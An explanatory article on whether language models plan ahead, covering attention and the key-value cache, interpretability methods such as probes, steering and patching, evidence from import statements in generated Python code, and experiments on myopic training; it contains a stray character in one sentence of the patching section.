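# Planning ahead in language models: how far in advance they prepare what they write

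## How a model that writes one token at a time can prepare for later ones

A language model is a program that continues text, which it reads and writes in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each step requires only a prediction of the next token, yet models write couplets that rhyme, stories whose openings set up their endings, and programs that start by importing libraries they use hundreds of tokens later.

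Researchers have two broad explanations for long-range order in a model's text. One is planning, in which early in the text the model computes something about later words, and that computation helps produce them. The other is improvisation, in which the model chooses each token to fit what came before it, and many good local choices produce the long-range order. Researchers can rarely tell which is right from the output alone, so most of the evidence comes from inside the model.

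### What the model stores as it goes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds its result to the vector. The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state, and the running sum across the layers is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

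Most of the computation in a layer treats each position on its own. The exception is attention, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes as the only step that makes tokens depend on one another. The model multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and at all earlier ones. With d for the length of a key, the calculation is:

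weight on position s = exp(query · key(s) / √d), divided by the sum of that quantity over all readable positions

result = sum over s of weight(s) × value(s)

A position contributes more of its value when its key matches the query well. Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, each in a separate attention head.

Attention at each position can't draw on later positions, so the hidden states at position 50 don't change when token 51 is added. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this formally as invariance under future tokens. Software can therefore compute each position's keys and values once and store them in a key-value cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this cache as the model's memory. Each step takes the old cache and one new token, and returns a longer cache and a prediction. At token 400,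 the model can therefore still use what it computed at token 10.

*InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the standard definition of a layer's keys and values, which are computed from the hidden states at that same layer. So if the model reaches a conclusion in layer 30 at an early position, later positions can use it from layer 31 upwards but not in layers 1 to 30. The conclusion can reach those lower layers only through a token the model writes.

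### Where a plan could be kept

A common objection is that a model carries no memory from one token to the next except the text itself, and so must rebuild any plan from scratch for each token.

The text fully determines what is in the model's cache. If the cache is deleted and the model is run over the same tokens again, it recomputes the same hidden states at every earlier position. At token 40, the model can therefore use what it computed at token 10 instead of having to work out a new plan. Those hidden states can also hold information that follows from the text but isn't stated in it. For example, if the text contains "17 × 23", a hidden state can hold the product, 391, before the model writes it.

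In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the information in a model's cache from the information in the visible words. They fixed the wording of a first exchange between a user and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. While the model processed that exchange, they added a vector for a concept, such as death or music, to the hidden states in the middle third of its layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model, in a second exchange, whether anyone had injected a concept. The visible words were identical with and without the injection, so only the cache differed. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without that explanation, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

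Whether or not this counts as introspection, later output depended on stored states in a way the wording cannot explain. But the experimenters put the content there themselves, so they showed that stored states can influence later output, not that models use them for plans. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to ordinary use. It reports that some models can use their earlier internal states to tell their own words from words someone else inserted into their reply, though this ability is highly unreliable.

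The cache cannot hold some things, such as the secret word in a game of Hangman. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a chat model that must pick a secret word and answer guesses about it. Suppose two words both fit everything said so far, but the next guess calls for a different answer depending on which is the secret. A model whose replies depend only on the visible conversation has the same distribution of answers in both cases, so it must go wrong in at least one. The researchers tested this by splitting conversations into branches, asking for the secret in one and proposing alternative words in the others. Standard chat models failed at every size. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could note the word in its reasoning, but the usual chat interfaces discard that reasoning between turns.

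The proof covers secrets that the model chooses freely. It doesn't rule out a model that always derives the same secret word from the same opening, because each text then has only one possible secret. The only random step in the writing is the software's sampling of each token, so hidden states can hold what the text implies, or a leaning towards one continuation among several, but not a random choice that hasn't appeared in the text. That seems to be enough for the plans discussed here, because the model can work out a suitable rhyme, or the libraries a program will need, from the text so far.

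### Forward and backward planning

The terms "forward planning" and "backward planning" come from *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). A model plans forward when it forms, at an earlier position, an internal representation of a later word or concept that helps cause the model to write it. It plans backward when it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to that word or concept. Suppose the answer to a question is "an elephant". The model plans forward if it represents *elephant* by the end of the question and this helps it write the word later. It plans backward if the same representation makes it write "an" instead of "a".

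Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the representation is in hidden states and explicit when the model writes the plan out, as an outline or as a chain of thought (reasoning in words before the answer). The open questions are about implicit planning, because an explicit plan is stored as text, which the model processes at later positions like any other text.

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent *Austin* as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing the name. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so *Austin* probably had no part in choosing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen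 use the word "planning" only for cases that involve both forward and backward planning.

Anticipation alone is weaker than either half of planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on produces a predictable sequence, and a researcher could probably read later numbers from its hidden states, but the task involves no planning, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use an intervention to distinguish planning from improvisation. They count a case as improvisation if the model has an internal feature for a future word but that feature affects the output only at the position just before the word.

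Their strict test for planning requires that suppressing the feature early change the next token, change at least one word leading up to the future word, and remove the future word from the output. In their work on rhyming, Maar and colleagues use a looser test, which requires a shift from one family of rhymes to another, with matching changes in the words before the rhyme. A model could pass the looser test and fail the strict one, so a claim that a model "plans" is hard to assess without knowing which criterion was used.

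### Training, and three meanings of "myopic"

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of existing text. At every position, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model scores best when its probabilities match how often each token follows in such a context. If two continuations are equally common, it does best by splitting its probability between them. Its predictions don't change the text it sees during pre-training, because the next position always contains the token from the original text.

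In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model writes a whole answer or carries out a whole task from its own sampled tokens. A grader, such as a set of tests for a program or a second model that imitates human preferences, scores the result. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well, so an early token can become more or less likely because of what the model did with it two hundred tokens later.

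People often call language models myopic because pre-training teaches them to predict the next token. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of the word. Cognitive myopia means that the model does not consider the future at all. Pre-training gives no reason to expect this, since predicting the next move in a chess game is easier for a system that works out the opponent's replies. Value or prediction myopia means that training shapes the computation at each position only to predict the next token. This is false of an ordinary transformer, because later positions read earlier ones through attention, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to help with later predictions. Consequence-blindness means that training ignores how an output affects the text that follows. This is true of pre-training on human text, because the text was finished before the model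 predicted any of it.

The last two are easy to confuse, and a commenter on the essay offers a toy model that distinguishes them. A shared component summarises an input. One predictor uses the summary to predict a first item, and another uses the summary and the true first item to predict a second. Training tunes the shared component for both predictions. If its capacity is limited, the component may trade some accuracy on the first item for better accuracy on the second, so it is not myopic about prediction.

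Now suppose the second item is always 0 when the first is 0, but very hard to guess when the first is 1. If training rewarded the consequences of outputs, the system would learn to output 0 first more often, because that would make the second item easier to predict. This training doesn't encourage that, because the second predictor always receives the first item from the data, whatever the first predictor guessed. The toy system is therefore consequence-blind, even though it prepares for later items.

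According to the essay, consequence-blindness starts to break down once the training text includes the output of language models. Reinforcement learning removes it completely, because the score depends on the model's own tokens. These properties of training don't guarantee what a trained model will do, and the essay also warns that a myopic training goal can still produce a model that is not myopic.

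### Three ways to look for a plan

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a given word will appear later. They often report its performance as an AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The logit lens also reads hidden states but needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the conversion into token probabilities that the model normally performs only after its last layer.

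A probe's good score shows that the information is present at that position, but the model may not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports an example from experiments on rhyming couplets. Most of the models had rhyme information in their hidden states at the line break after the first line, but while writing the second line they drew on the last word of the first line instead. The prompt may also make the later content easy to guess, in which case the probe may be detecting the topic of the request rather than anything the model has prepared.

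Steering goes further by changing a hidden state and watching the output. Maar and colleagues build their steering vectors from two groups of prompts, A and B, such as first lines that end in two different rhymes:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state over group B − average hidden state over group A)

The researchers add this vector at a single token near the end of the prompt and let the model continue writing. If the later rhyme changes to B, the state at that token can influence a word several tokens later. If the words before the rhyme also change to suit it, that is evidence of backward planning.

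This evidence is causal, but it needs careful interpretation. A large enough push can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Nainani and colleagues encountered this when they suppressed features for the word "for" in a programming task and the model produced invalid code. They classified the case as "can't say" because the word also appeared in the prompt. The position where the steering vector is added also matters. Steering at the last word of a line may alter the model's representation of that word, and the model could then use the altered representation to produce a rhyme at the end of the next line without having planned it. Changes in the intervening words make this explanation less likely, though they do not exclude it for every model.

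Activation patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run into another. It is the best of the three for finding the route that information takes. Maar and colleagues used it on Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, copying the outputs of just two attention heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering on the next token. Both heads read from the end of the first line, so they appear to carry the rhyme forward. However, the result applies only to the pairs of runs compared, and other routes may matter more in other texts. Because one run in each pair was steered, the doubts about steering apply here too.

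### How far is "ahead"?

The planning horizon is the distance from a hidden state to the furthest content ahead that researchers can show the state prepares. They measure it in tokens, or in steps for an agent (a model that uses tools such as a code editor or browser).

A line of verse is about ten tokens long. In the best-known rhyming example, candidate rhymes are active in the model six tokens before it writes one. A short program runs to hundreds of tokens, but a plan inside it can be much shorter. In one of the programs that Nainani and colleagues studied, a feature at the word "sorted" prepared an index number that came eleven tokens later. An agent's session can reach tens of thousands of tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning horizon also varies with the task, and that predictions draw most on recent computation, although earlier stretches of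 text remain informative.

Probes are much easier to use than interventions over long distances. To measure the effect of an intervention, the researcher has to let the model keep writing, and over several hundred tokens sampling alone will make two runs of the same prompt diverge. Separating the intervention's effect from that divergence takes many repeated runs. A probe needs only a finished text and the model's hidden states for it, but a good score at long range could come from a plan or from a prompt that gave the ending away.

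## Import statements: naming a library before writing the code that uses it

A Python program can use a library, a ready-made collection of functions, only after importing it by name, and programmers by convention put their imports at the top of the file. Suppose someone asks a model for a script that reads a table of sales and prints the total revenue for each region. Two libraries suit the job. csv is a small module that comes with Python and passes the program one row at a time. pandas is a large add-on that loads the whole table and can total a column by group in a single line. With pandas, the script might look like this:

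```
import pandas as pd

# about 300 tokens: reading the command line,
# tidying region names, checking the dates

sales = pd.read_csv(path)
print(sales.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum())
```

The model names a library at the second token, right after "import", and first calls it about 300 tokens later. If it had written "csv" instead, the script would need to end in a loop that reads each row and keeps a running total.

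Programmers rarely need to know their imports in advance, because they can write a loop, notice that it needs csv, and scroll up to add the import. The finished file doesn't show the order in which its lines were written. A model trained on the file therefore has to predict the import before the code that uses it, even though the programmer may have added the import last.

### What a good prediction requires

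Let "program" stand for everything below the imports. The probability of a particular import is then a sum over all the programs that might follow:

P(import) = sum over programs of P(program) × P(import given program)

The last factor is usually close to 0 or 1, because finished code leaves little doubt about which libraries it needs. Kabir, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ZS4C*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 code snippets without their imports and asked for the missing lines, then passed any compiler errors back for correction. Their system achieved an F1 score of 0.98 in a comparison with an earlier tool for Java, where 1.0 would mean no wrong or missing imports. So the hard part of predicting an import from the top of a file is estimating the other factor, P(program).

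Here is the sum for the sales script, with invented probabilities and only four possible programs:

| Program | P(program) | Library it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Load the table and total it by group | 0.55 | pandas |
| Loop over rows, using column names | 0.30 | csv |
| Loop over rows, using column positions | 0.10 | csv |
| Open the file and split each line at the commas | 0.05 | neither |

If every program imported exactly what it used, the model should assign pandas a probability of 0.55 and csv 0.40. In practice, some programs use a library without importing it, so the last factor is below 1 when the library is used, and some import a library they never use, so it is above 0 when the library isn't used. With 0.98 and 0.02 in place of 1 and 0, the probability for pandas is 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.02, which is still about 0.55.

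The model needs only the total, and it could arrive at 0.55 without representing any of the four programs if similar requests in its training text led to pandas a little over half the time. A suitable import is therefore weak evidence of planning when the library is broad and the task is typical of it. Narrow imports are stronger evidence. Python's `defaultdict` is a dictionary that supplies a starting value for each new key. It is useful for adding up rows in a loop, but whether this script needs it depends on how the model will write that loop, which doesn't exist yet.

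With pandas at 0.55 and csv at 0.40, sampling determines which library the script imports, so the model can adapt to the result only afterwards. Once "csv" is in the text, the pandas program is ruled out and the remaining programs become more likely. The probability of the loop that uses column names rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. A good predictor has to make this adjustment, because in its training text the code below an import nearly always uses the imported library.

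### Four explanations of a correct import

Suppose the model writes `import pandas as pd` and the script goes on to use pandas properly. There are at least four explanations.

- **Preparation.** Before writing the import, the model represented the particular calls it would make, such as `read_csv` and `groupby`, and this helped produce the import.
- **Association.** Requests about tables go with pandas in the training text. The model represented the kind of task but no particular call.
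- **Habit.** Many Python files open with the same few imports, and the model reproduces them whatever the task.
- **Self-prompting.** The import came about for whatever reason, and its presence in the text then made the model use pandas later.

These explanations can combine. Self-prompting explains only why the import turned out to be correct, so one of the others has to explain why the model wrote it. Only preparation counts as planning the calls in advance, and association followed by self-prompting would produce many correct imports without any such planning.

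Each explanation makes different predictions about errors, and about what the model writes if a researcher changes the import and lets it carry on:

| Explanation | Unused imports | Missing imports | pandas import swapped for csv | pandas import deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Rare | Rare | Some pandas calls persist, much the same ones each time | The planned pandas calls appear without an import |
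| Association | Found where a script departs from what is usual for its task | Common for small helpers that the task doesn't suggest | Some pandas calls persist, but they vary between runs | Varied pandas calls appear without an import |
| Habit | Common, with the same libraries across unrelated tasks | Common for anything outside the usual few | The later code hardly changes | The later code hardly changes |
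| Self-prompting | Rare, because an import invites its own use | Rare, because the model avoids what it hasn't imported | The code changes over to csv | Use of pandas falls |

### What generated code shows

The most direct counts come from *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators checked 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written for realistic tasks, comparing each file with its prompt and the libraries' documentation. They found 79 missing imports in 54 files, but only 11 unused imports in 9 files.

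If models wrote imports only out of habit, more of them would go unused. The small number of unused imports is consistent with self-prompting, but the 79 missing imports are not, because self-prompting predicts that a model will avoid libraries it hasn't imported. An import may well encourage the model to use a library, but a missing import does much less to discourage it. The missing imports are also evidence against thorough preparation. In some files, the code used parts of AutoGen, a framework for building agents, without the line `import autogen`.

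Those rates probably don't carry over to ordinary scripts. The tasks came from projects built on LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, frameworks whose developers often reorganise them, and a model can leave out an import because it doesn't know where a component is now located. The most common fault also involved location, with 93 imports that named something real but gave the wrong location for it. The counts also cover only errors, with no total of correct imports for comparison.

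Newer models don't always do better. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025) found GPT-4o up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo on names that the code used but never declared or imported. The checker reports undeclared variables and missing imports under the same messages, so the share due to imports is unknown. Reinforcement learning could also reduce missing imports more than unused ones, because a grader that runs the script will detect only the missing ones.

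An example from Majdoub and colleagues suggests how specific an import block can be. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file. The answer was about 60 lines long, and at the top it imported a PDF loader, a text splitter, a search index, an embedding model, a chat model and a question-answering chain, the parts such a program typically needs. Three of the import lines no longer worked with the current version of LangChain.

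A list that detailed may reflect preparation, but a model that had seen many programs of this type could also reproduce it by association, since they follow a standard pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require a task with several equally good designs.

### Favourite libraries

Association and habit would both lead a model to favour certain libraries beyond what its programs need. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, released between 2022 and 2024, 525 Python tasks whose descriptions named none of the external libraries in the reference solution. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. When a model imported NumPy, the standard library for numerical arrays, the reference solution did not use it in 35% to 45% of cases. The models used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars,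 a newer library that does much the same job.

The excess varied by library. GPT-4o-mini imported NumPy, a general-purpose library, in 181 tasks where the reference solution also imported it and in 133 where it didn't. For scikit-learn, a specialised machine-learning library, the figures were 84 and 4. Habit could explain many of the NumPy imports but few of the scikit-learn ones, which depended closely on the task.

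A model's code may still use a library that the reference solution doesn't import. Twist and colleagues counted import lines without checking whether each import was used, and they describe models importing NumPy for simple calculations that plain Python could handle. This could be self-prompting, where the model imports NumPy out of habit and then writes code that uses it because the import is there. It could equally be that the model already tended to compute averages with NumPy, so the import correctly predicted the code that followed, even though that code didn't need NumPy. The standard prompt also told models to use at least one external library, but removing that instruction barely changed the pattern in a follow-up with two of the models.

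Twist and colleagues also ran each of five project requests 100 times per model, which gives a direct estimate of P(import). All eight models imported Beautiful Soup and Requests every time they wrote a web scraper. For a web server, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported FastAPI in 48% of answers and Flask, an older alternative, in 39%. It also imported Pydantic and Uvicorn, two libraries that usually accompany FastAPI, in 48% each. The equal shares suggest that the same answers imported all three libraries. The model may have prepared a FastAPI program before writing the imports, or it may have written "FastAPI" on a random draw and then added the libraries that usually accompany it.

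Asking a model which library it would choose doesn't solve the problem. Twist and colleagues compared models' ranked recommendations with the libraries and languages they used, and found little agreement. For example, GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first for a low-latency trading platform but wrote it in Python every time. When prompted to list the best languages before writing the code, it used C++ every time. The list acted as an explicit plan, and without one the model seems to have defaulted to Python.

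### Names that don't exist

Models sometimes import things that don't exist. Majdoub and colleagues found 28 such imports in their 100 files, including `OpenAIGym`, which the code tried to import from OpenAI's Python library. *No More Import Errors* (2026) reports that 45.1% of 13,648 respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow Developer Survey listed invented packages or configuration among the mistakes that had lost them the most time. It also reports import errors in 18 of 103 tasks in which GPT-5.2 wrote tests for Java projects.

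Some import names that can't be installed belong to real libraries. For example, the image library that installs as `opencv-python` is imported as `cv2`. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that only 5 of 24 answers with this kind of mismatch included an installation step. Counting every uninstallable name as invented therefore overstates the number of invented names.

An invented name is hard to explain by habit, since the training text would contain few examples to copy. The model might be preparing, making up a plausible name for a component it needs later in the script. Association can also produce such a name by joining words that often occur together, such as "OpenAI" and "Gym", a toolkit OpenAI once published. How the script uses the name would help to distinguish these explanations. If the later code calls it in a definite role, with arguments that suit the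 role, preparation becomes more likely, though self-prompting would still need ruling out. The published counts don't include how the names are used.

### The swap test and the resampling test

Examining finished files can't distinguish the four explanations, because the import and the code below it both depend on the same request. Two experiments could do more to distinguish them, but no published study appears to have run either one at an import line.

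The swap test changes the import and observes what the model writes next:

1. Choose tasks that either of two libraries could handle, with prompts that name neither. Have the model write each script 100 times, and keep the tasks where it picks each library fairly often.
2. Cut a pandas script immediately after its imports and make four versions: one unchanged, one with csv in place of pandas, one with the import deleted, and one with an irrelevant library such as `wave`, which reads sound files.
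3. Add the opening line of the first function to all four. Otherwise the model may simply write the deleted import again.
4. Let the model finish each version 100 times.
5. Record which libraries the new code calls, which functions it uses, whether it imports them further down, and whether the script runs. Type checkers can do part of this. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) used two of them, mypy and pyright, to catch calls to library features that don't exist.

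If scripts with `import wave` start handling sound files, then self-prompting is strong, meaning that the import the model has written strongly influences the code that follows. If scripts with `import csv` still call pandas, something in the prompt is counteracting the written import.

If the model goes straight from the request to the imports, replacing pandas with csv gives exactly the text the model would have written if it had sampled csv itself. The hidden states are then identical too, so no trace of the pandas run remains. The test can measure how much the later code depends on the import and how much on the request, but it can't recover a plan specific to the interrupted pandas run.

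To avoid this, the researcher can let the model write 250 tokens of the pandas script, stop it just before the first pandas call, and then change the import. The code written by that point may already suit pandas, for instance by naming a variable `df`, the usual name for a pandas table. Such choices would hint at backward planning if they appear more often than in csv scripts. The import itself could also have prompted them, so the comparison needs runs in which the researcher supplied the pandas import as well as runs in which the model chose it.

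The resampling test leaves the text alone and asks how much the model has settled by the time it has written the imports:

1. Fix the request and one import block, and sample 100 complete scripts from that point.
2. List the library functions that each script calls, and measure how much the lists agree.
3. Repeat with the request alone, asking for the functions first and the imports last. Count how many of these scripts need each library.
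4. Compare that share with the probability the model gave the import when it had to write it first. Do this across many tasks, and for narrow imports such as `defaultdict` as well as broad ones.

Wide disagreement between scripts in the second step would be good evidence that the model had not settled on particular calls. Scripts that begin from the same text begin from the same hidden states, so if one uses `groupby` and another a hand-written loop, those states did not determine which one the model would use. Agreement would be much weaker evidence of planning, because the request may allow only one sensible function, which the model could work out when it reaches the call.

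The last two steps check the sum over programs against the model's own behaviour. If the model imports `defaultdict` because it associates it with a type of task, the probability of `defaultdict` should be about the same for all tasks of that type. If the model is preparing for the code it will write, the probability should rise and fall with the share of scripts that go on to use `defaultdict`, even among similar tasks. Small differences wouldn't mean much, because asking for imports last may itself change how the model writes.

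### Looking inside the model

Activation patching could test whether a hidden state at the import line helps produce a call 300 tokens later, which behaviour alone can't show. For example, two requests might both lead to `import pandas as pd`, one for regional totals, which should end in `groupby`, and one for a moving average, which should end in `rolling`. Researchers could copy the hidden states at the import tokens from the first run into the second, leaving the words unchanged, and see which function the second script calls. A switch to `groupby` would mean that the import line carried something about the particular call. If the科 function stayed the same, the model might have stored a plan elsewhere or reread the request when it needed to, as most models did with the first line of a couplet in the rhyming experiments.

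Researchers have used patching on code before. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) patches the residual stream while models read code that contains competing cues about what it does. It also warns that results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on how researchers measure the effect. These choices would matter even more over 300 tokens.

The closest causal evidence on library choice comes from steering. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For pairs of libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow or NumPy and CuPy, they built steering vectors from prompts that asked for each one, much as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. They added each vector at one layer while the model answered prompts that mentioned neither library.

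The steering vectors moved the output substantially towards the chosen library in all three models, often even when the prompt asked for the other library. Common libraries were easier to induce than rare ones, and strong steering made the code repetitive or incomplete. These results suggest that a preference for a library is partly a direction in the model's hidden states.

That preference could still be mere association. Rahman and colleagues added their vector at every token, including while the model wrote the library calls, so the experiment doesn't separate the choice of import from the choice of each call. A more precise experiment would steer only at the end of the request and supply the same import with and without steering. Any change in the later calls would then have to come from the steered states rather than from the written import.

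Other related studies don't test whether models prepare later code when they write import lines. *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* (2023) blanked out parts of import statements and of the calls that followed them, then had models fill the gaps, which measures whether a model knows the names in a library. Interventions on short programs have found plans over much shorter distances, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probes agents' hidden states for properties of programs.

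### Why an agent's imports are weaker evidence

Everything so far assumes that the model writes the file once, from top to bottom. But a coding agent can run its script, read an error about a missing name, and add the import afterwards. The finished file then looks the same as one that had the import from the start. Written reasoning has a similar effect, since the model may name pandas there before it starts the file.

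*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents had submitted to software projects. Of these, 29.5% imported at least one library, but only 1.3% added a new entry to the project's list of required packages. The agents used 3,988 different external packages, far more than in the single-prompt study. Twist and Zhang suggest that the context of a whole project encourages this variety. An agent can read the project's existing files, which show which libraries the project uses and how to import them, so it has less need to plan ahead.

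Their data consist of the changes each agent submitted, which don't show whether it wrote an import before or after the code that needed it. An analysis of eight agents, cited in *No More Import Errors*, found that import errors were the largest category of error in the agents' working sessions, at 23% of the total. To use an agent's imports as evidence of planning, a researcher would need the full log of its edits and could count only the imports it wrote before any call to the library and before any error message had mentioned the library.

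## Why next-token training rewards preparation for later tokens

Pre-training scores a model on one token at a time, but it also trains early hidden states to help with later predictions, because later positions use those states through attention. For example, the training loss on a function call can shape the model's computation 300 tokens before it.

### How a later error changes earlier computation

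At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.00. Training adds up the losses over a whole passage and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the total changes as each parameter changes. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

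Take a passage of three tokens, x1, x2 and x3. At position 1, the model reads x1, computes a hidden state h1 and predicts x2. At position 2, it reads x2, uses attention to read h1, and predicts x3. With L1 and L2 for the two losses:

total loss = L1(h1) + L2(h1, x2)

gradient for h1 = (rate of change of L1 with h1) + (rate of change of L2 with h1)

The last term exists because of attention. If a different h1 would help the model predict x3, training moves the parameters towards producing it, even though the output at position 1 is scored only as a prediction of x2.

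Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, extend this to passages of any length. A real transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but they imagine a separate copy at each one to keep the effects apart. The full gradient is then:

sum over positions i, and over positions j from i onwards, of the gradient of the loss at j with respect to the parameters at i

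The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, and the terms with j > i train it to help later positions. A passage with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second. Later tokens have less influence than these counts suggest, because many of the terms are tiny. When Wu and colleagues measured both parts during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the next-token part was consistently larger.

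In the sales script, the loss at `groupby` contributes to the gradient for the hidden states at the request and the import line, as long as the whole script fits into one training passage.

### Why preparation has a cost

A hidden state has a fixed length and a layer has a fixed number of parameters, so x2 and x3 can compete for capacity, like the two items in the toy model of a shared component. Suppose position 1 devotes a share s of its computation to x3 and the rest to x2, with these invented losses:

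L1 = s²

L2 = (1 − s)²

At s = 0, the model predicts x2 as well as it can. Raising s slightly from there barely increases L1 but lowers L2 at a rate of 2, so training raises s. It stops at s = 0.5, where L1 rises as fast as L2 falls. The total loss there is 0.5, down from 1 at s = 0, but the model predicts x2 less well than it could.

The balance depends on how hard x2 is. If x2 is easy, so that L1 is only 0.1 × s², training settles on a share of about 0.91 for x3. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly predicts that real models will probably spend most of their computation at easy tokens on preparing for later ones.

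### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier computation can also help later positions without such a trade-off. Wu and colleagues define pre-caching as computing something at one position because it helps later positions, even when it is irrelevant to the next token. They call computation breadcrumbs when it serves the next token and also happens to help later ones.

Observing a trained model rarely shows which of these has occurred. The essay cites experiments in which models recalled facts about a noun as soon as it appeared. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The essay treats this as preparation for later tokens. But the next word could also be "in", and knowing the location might help the model predict that a little. If so, the retrieval would be partly a breadcrumb.

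### Training without the later terms

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models with the later terms removed, which they call myopic training. Each position still reads the hidden states at earlier positions, but training treats those states as fixed inputs. The loss at position 2 can therefore teach the model to read h1 better, but not to produce a more useful h1.

The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be close to zero. The gap could also be small despite a lot of pre-caching, if worse predictions of the next token nearly cancel the ordinary model's gains on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated the harm to next-token prediction separately, as described below for GPT-2.

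They began with an artificial task that a small model can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x(n) and a signal for which of two rules gives the answer y(n):

with probability p: y(n) = sin(10 × x(n−1)) + sin(10 × x(n−2)) + ... + sin(10 × x(n−10))

otherwise: y(n) = x(n)

The sum starts at the previous position, so sin(10 × x(n)) is never useful at position n itself, though it may be useful at the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, then add ten of them in its second. Without stored sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

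Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences for each value of p. The table gives the losses divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| p | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than always answering zero. Probes found sin(10 × x(n)) in the ordinary model's first layer at position n, and the sines from earlier positions only in the second layer, as the two-step method would require. The probes were linear, so they could not have computed the sine from x(n) themselves. Even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the stored sines are never used, the ordinary model still computed them.

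Wu and colleagues also tested multiplication, a less artificial case. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. Each digit was a separate token, with the units first. When a four-digit number was multiplied by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. With the eight-digit number first, the scores were much closer, at 51% and 41%. Both models were essentially perfect when the first number had three digits or fewer, and both failed completely on two eight-digit numbers.

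In a further test, the researchers padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so an ordinary model could use the spare computation at those positions to work on the product. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding and reached 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers. The myopic model fell from 39% to 5% on the same pairs. Its training did not reward work on the product during the zeros, and the longer input may have made the relevant digits harder to find.

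### Ordinary language

The gap was much smaller for language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token specialist reading the ordinary model's states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model gave the true next token about 11% less probability (geometric mean). Removing access to earlier positions altogether raised the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text, even though training never shaped its hidden states for later use. In a model of this size, breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit.

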